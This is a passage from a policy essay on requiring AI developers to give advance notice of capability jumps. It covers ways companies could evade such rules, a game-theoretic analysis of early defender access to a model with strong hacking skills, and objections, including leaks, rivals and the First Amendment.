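If notice depends on a test result, a company can put off the test. Charnock and colleagues propose requiring scores at least every 90 days, which would limit such delays. But they acknowledge that some of the best tests need a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably, and that the strongest models may be close to the maximum scores. Regulators would need to replace old tests regularly, and perhaps run some themselves without telling the company which ones in advance.

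A company could also release a large improvement in small steps. Suppose the rule requires notice of a ten-point gain on some test, and a company makes five updates of four points each. If the rule compares each update only with the previous version, the company can gain 20 points without giving notice. If it compares each update with the last version the company reported, the company must give notice at the third update, when the total gain reaches 12 points. A 2025 proposal by Anthropic would partly address this by requiring new safety documents when a company adds a "substantial and new capability" to an existing model, though only at deployment.

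A developer could avoid a rule that applied only to products with new names by giving a new model an old name, or by leaving the model unchanged and improving the software around it, such as the tools that let it plan and check its work. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends regulating developers, because today's systems get their abilities from a combination of models, surrounding software and computing power. The duty to give advance notice could cover a developer's most capable system, whatever its name.

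Vague notices are hard to prevent. "We expect significant improvements in the coming months" would be true of nearly every developer nearly all the time. A standard form could instead ask for the new model's expected scores on named tests alongside the current product's scores, the range of likely release dates, and the company's confidence in each forecast. Regulators could later compare these forecasts with what happened, so a company that predicted a jump every quarter but made only one a year would soon have a poor record.

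If a rule applies only when a model is released, a company can avoid it by using its best model only internally. This is the most serious gap, because the company could go on benefiting from the model for years. The August blueprint closes much of this gap by counting internal use as deployment and requiring developers to file every quarter even if they release nothing.

### Who would benefit from public notice?

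Customers would benefit from advance notice, because they could wait for the next model or negotiate an upgrade. The $120 million of deferred sales in the example is therefore not a cost to society as a whole. Some of it is money customers would have spent on something they would soon regret buying, and the $30 million that goes to rivals pays for services customers still receive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that transparency can improve consumers' decisions and increase competition and accountability.

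Network defenders could install overdue updates, take vulnerable systems offline and arrange extra staff before a model with strong hacking skills is released. A month's notice may be too short for much of this work. Software companies take about 63 days on average to fix known flaws, according to figures used in *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026). Defenders also need someone to coordinate them. In August 2026, the Trump administration reduced its planned Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software flaws from a broad coordination system to one that mainly sorts reports and removes duplicates, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

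Public notice would also let voters and legislators argue about a model before its developer had made all the important decisions. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that much of the best information about automated AI research stays inside companies, and that rapid progress could leave the government and public unprepared. Confidential notice helps officials prepare, but the public can't judge their response. Officials might do nothing about a serious danger or use the information to favour a particular company.

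### A head start for defenders

Defenders may gain more from using a new model early than from being told about it in advance. Landolt and colleagues analyse early access as a game between an AI company, attackers and defenders. The company decides how many weeks defenders can use the new model before attackers can get it.

Attackers have to find a flaw and write a working attack. Defenders have to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better model raises its chance of success. The model's estimated success rates imply these average times for a single flaw:

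| Who has which model | Defenders ship a patch after | Attackers have a working attack after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both have Claude Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only defenders have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model doubles the attackers' lead from about one and a half weeks to three, because Mythos Preview improved attacking skills more than defensive ones and defenders have more steps to complete. Giving it only to defenders lets them ship the patch first, on average. These figures leave out a kind of attack included in the full game, where attackers study a released patch to work out how to attack users who haven't installed it.

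In the full game, the company tries to reduce harm to defenders but incurs a penalty for each week it delays public release. The best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks when there were two flaws to fix, and about 12 weeks when there was one. The 24-week head start reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. Landolt and colleagues also tested four changes from one model to the next under varying assumptions about capabilities, and some head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases.

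The direction of this result is more convincing than the number of days. Landolt and colleagues had no data on what delay costs a company, so they chose a value and showed how the answer changes with it. They estimated capabilities by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts, who read test results and judged each model's chance of completing a step. The game also leaves out rival developers, so attackers can't get an equally good model from someone else during the head start.

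Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview 63 days before it released Fable 5 to the public. Mozilla used that access to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. This supports early access, but limiting it to selected partners leaves out many organisations that also need protection.

Companies may give defenders a shorter head start than society would want. The company in the game counts harm to defenders as its own loss, but one that cared only about revenue would release the model to everyone at once. The game also leaves out customers who put off buying the current model when they hear about the programme, and including them would make each week of delay more expensive. The game is therefore a reason for rules on early access, but not for announcing every capability jump to the public.

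### Objections and possible answers

Confidential notice could leak to customers. If each person who knew had an independent 1% chance of leaking the news within a month, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with 20 people and 63% with 100, so keeping the group small helps a lot. With 20 people, the expected sales loss in the example would be at most about $5.5 million, compared with $30 million for public notice. The rule could also require the company to publish the main facts after a serious leak, so that some customers didn't know more than others.

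News of a capability jump could make rivals work faster. Confidential notice reduces this risk, and a public notice could include test results without explaining how the company achieved them. If several developers had to publish on the same dates, none would give its rivals a head start by publishing first. Some risk would remain, because even bare results show rivals what is possible.

Early access gives trusted partners an advantage over other customers. To limit this, the government could publish the criteria for choosing partners, and companies could let anyone who signs a contract during the notice period upgrade or cancel. That right would also reduce the harm a secret launch date does to customers. It would cost a company little if its contracts already included new models, but more if the company hoped to tie customers to the old one.

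A company can tell regulators that its model is much better at hacking without revealing how it trained the model. The August blueprint would exempt trade secrets from public records requests. It would require public summaries only about safety, testing and oversight, which are less commercially sensitive. Regulators should still collect only what they can use and protect.

American companies might argue that a public notice rule violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court applied a more lenient standard to rules that require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising. A notice that lists test scores and dates would be easier to defend under that standard than one that makes a company call its model dangerous. But a court might not apply the standard to a product that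 the company isn't advertising yet. State rules face a separate threat because, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, an order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

### Matching the rule to the motive

A rule designed only around lost sales could fail if the company is silent for another reason.

| Why the company is silent | What could help | What would remain |
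|---|---|---|
| It wants to protect current sales | Confidential notice, followed by a short public notice | Leaks, and some lost sales |
| It fears rivals | Reporting results but not methods, with a delay before publication | Rivals learn what is possible |
| It fears officials | Published criteria, and no penalty for honest disclosure | Officials may still find a real danger |
| It wants to avoid awkward questions | Scheduled tests, inspections and whistleblower protection | Problems that nobody tests for |
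| It has found security flaws | Private warnings to people who can fix them | Organisations outside the programme |
| It isn't sure of its results | Ranges, and a right to correct honest mistakes | False alarms |
| It lacks computing power | Notice without a promised release date | Customers don't know how long to wait |

Limits on officials' powers might reassure a company that fears them, which confidentiality doesn't do. Under the August blueprint, the government couldn't penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. It could halt a dangerous model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. To do so, the court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was happening or imminent. These limits would make honesty less risky, though a developer with a truly dangerous model could still expect a delay.

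A workable rule could give each audience a different notice. Regulators would get test results on a fixed schedule, including for models used only internally. Defenders would get early access to models with dangerous hacking skills. The public would get a short notice, perhaps 30 days before general release, with scores that customers could compare with the current model's. In the example, that month of public notice would cost the company about $30 million, while regulators could have known about the model for much longer.

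The hardest case is a model the company never plans to release. Customers won't put off buying current products to wait for one they can never buy, so lost sales are a poor reason to keep the model secret. The public could still have a considerable interest in knowing about it, especially if the company is using it to build even stronger models. Regulators could publish regular summaries of what internal models can do without naming the developers, but so few companies are at the frontier that rivals might easily guess which one had made the biggest advance.
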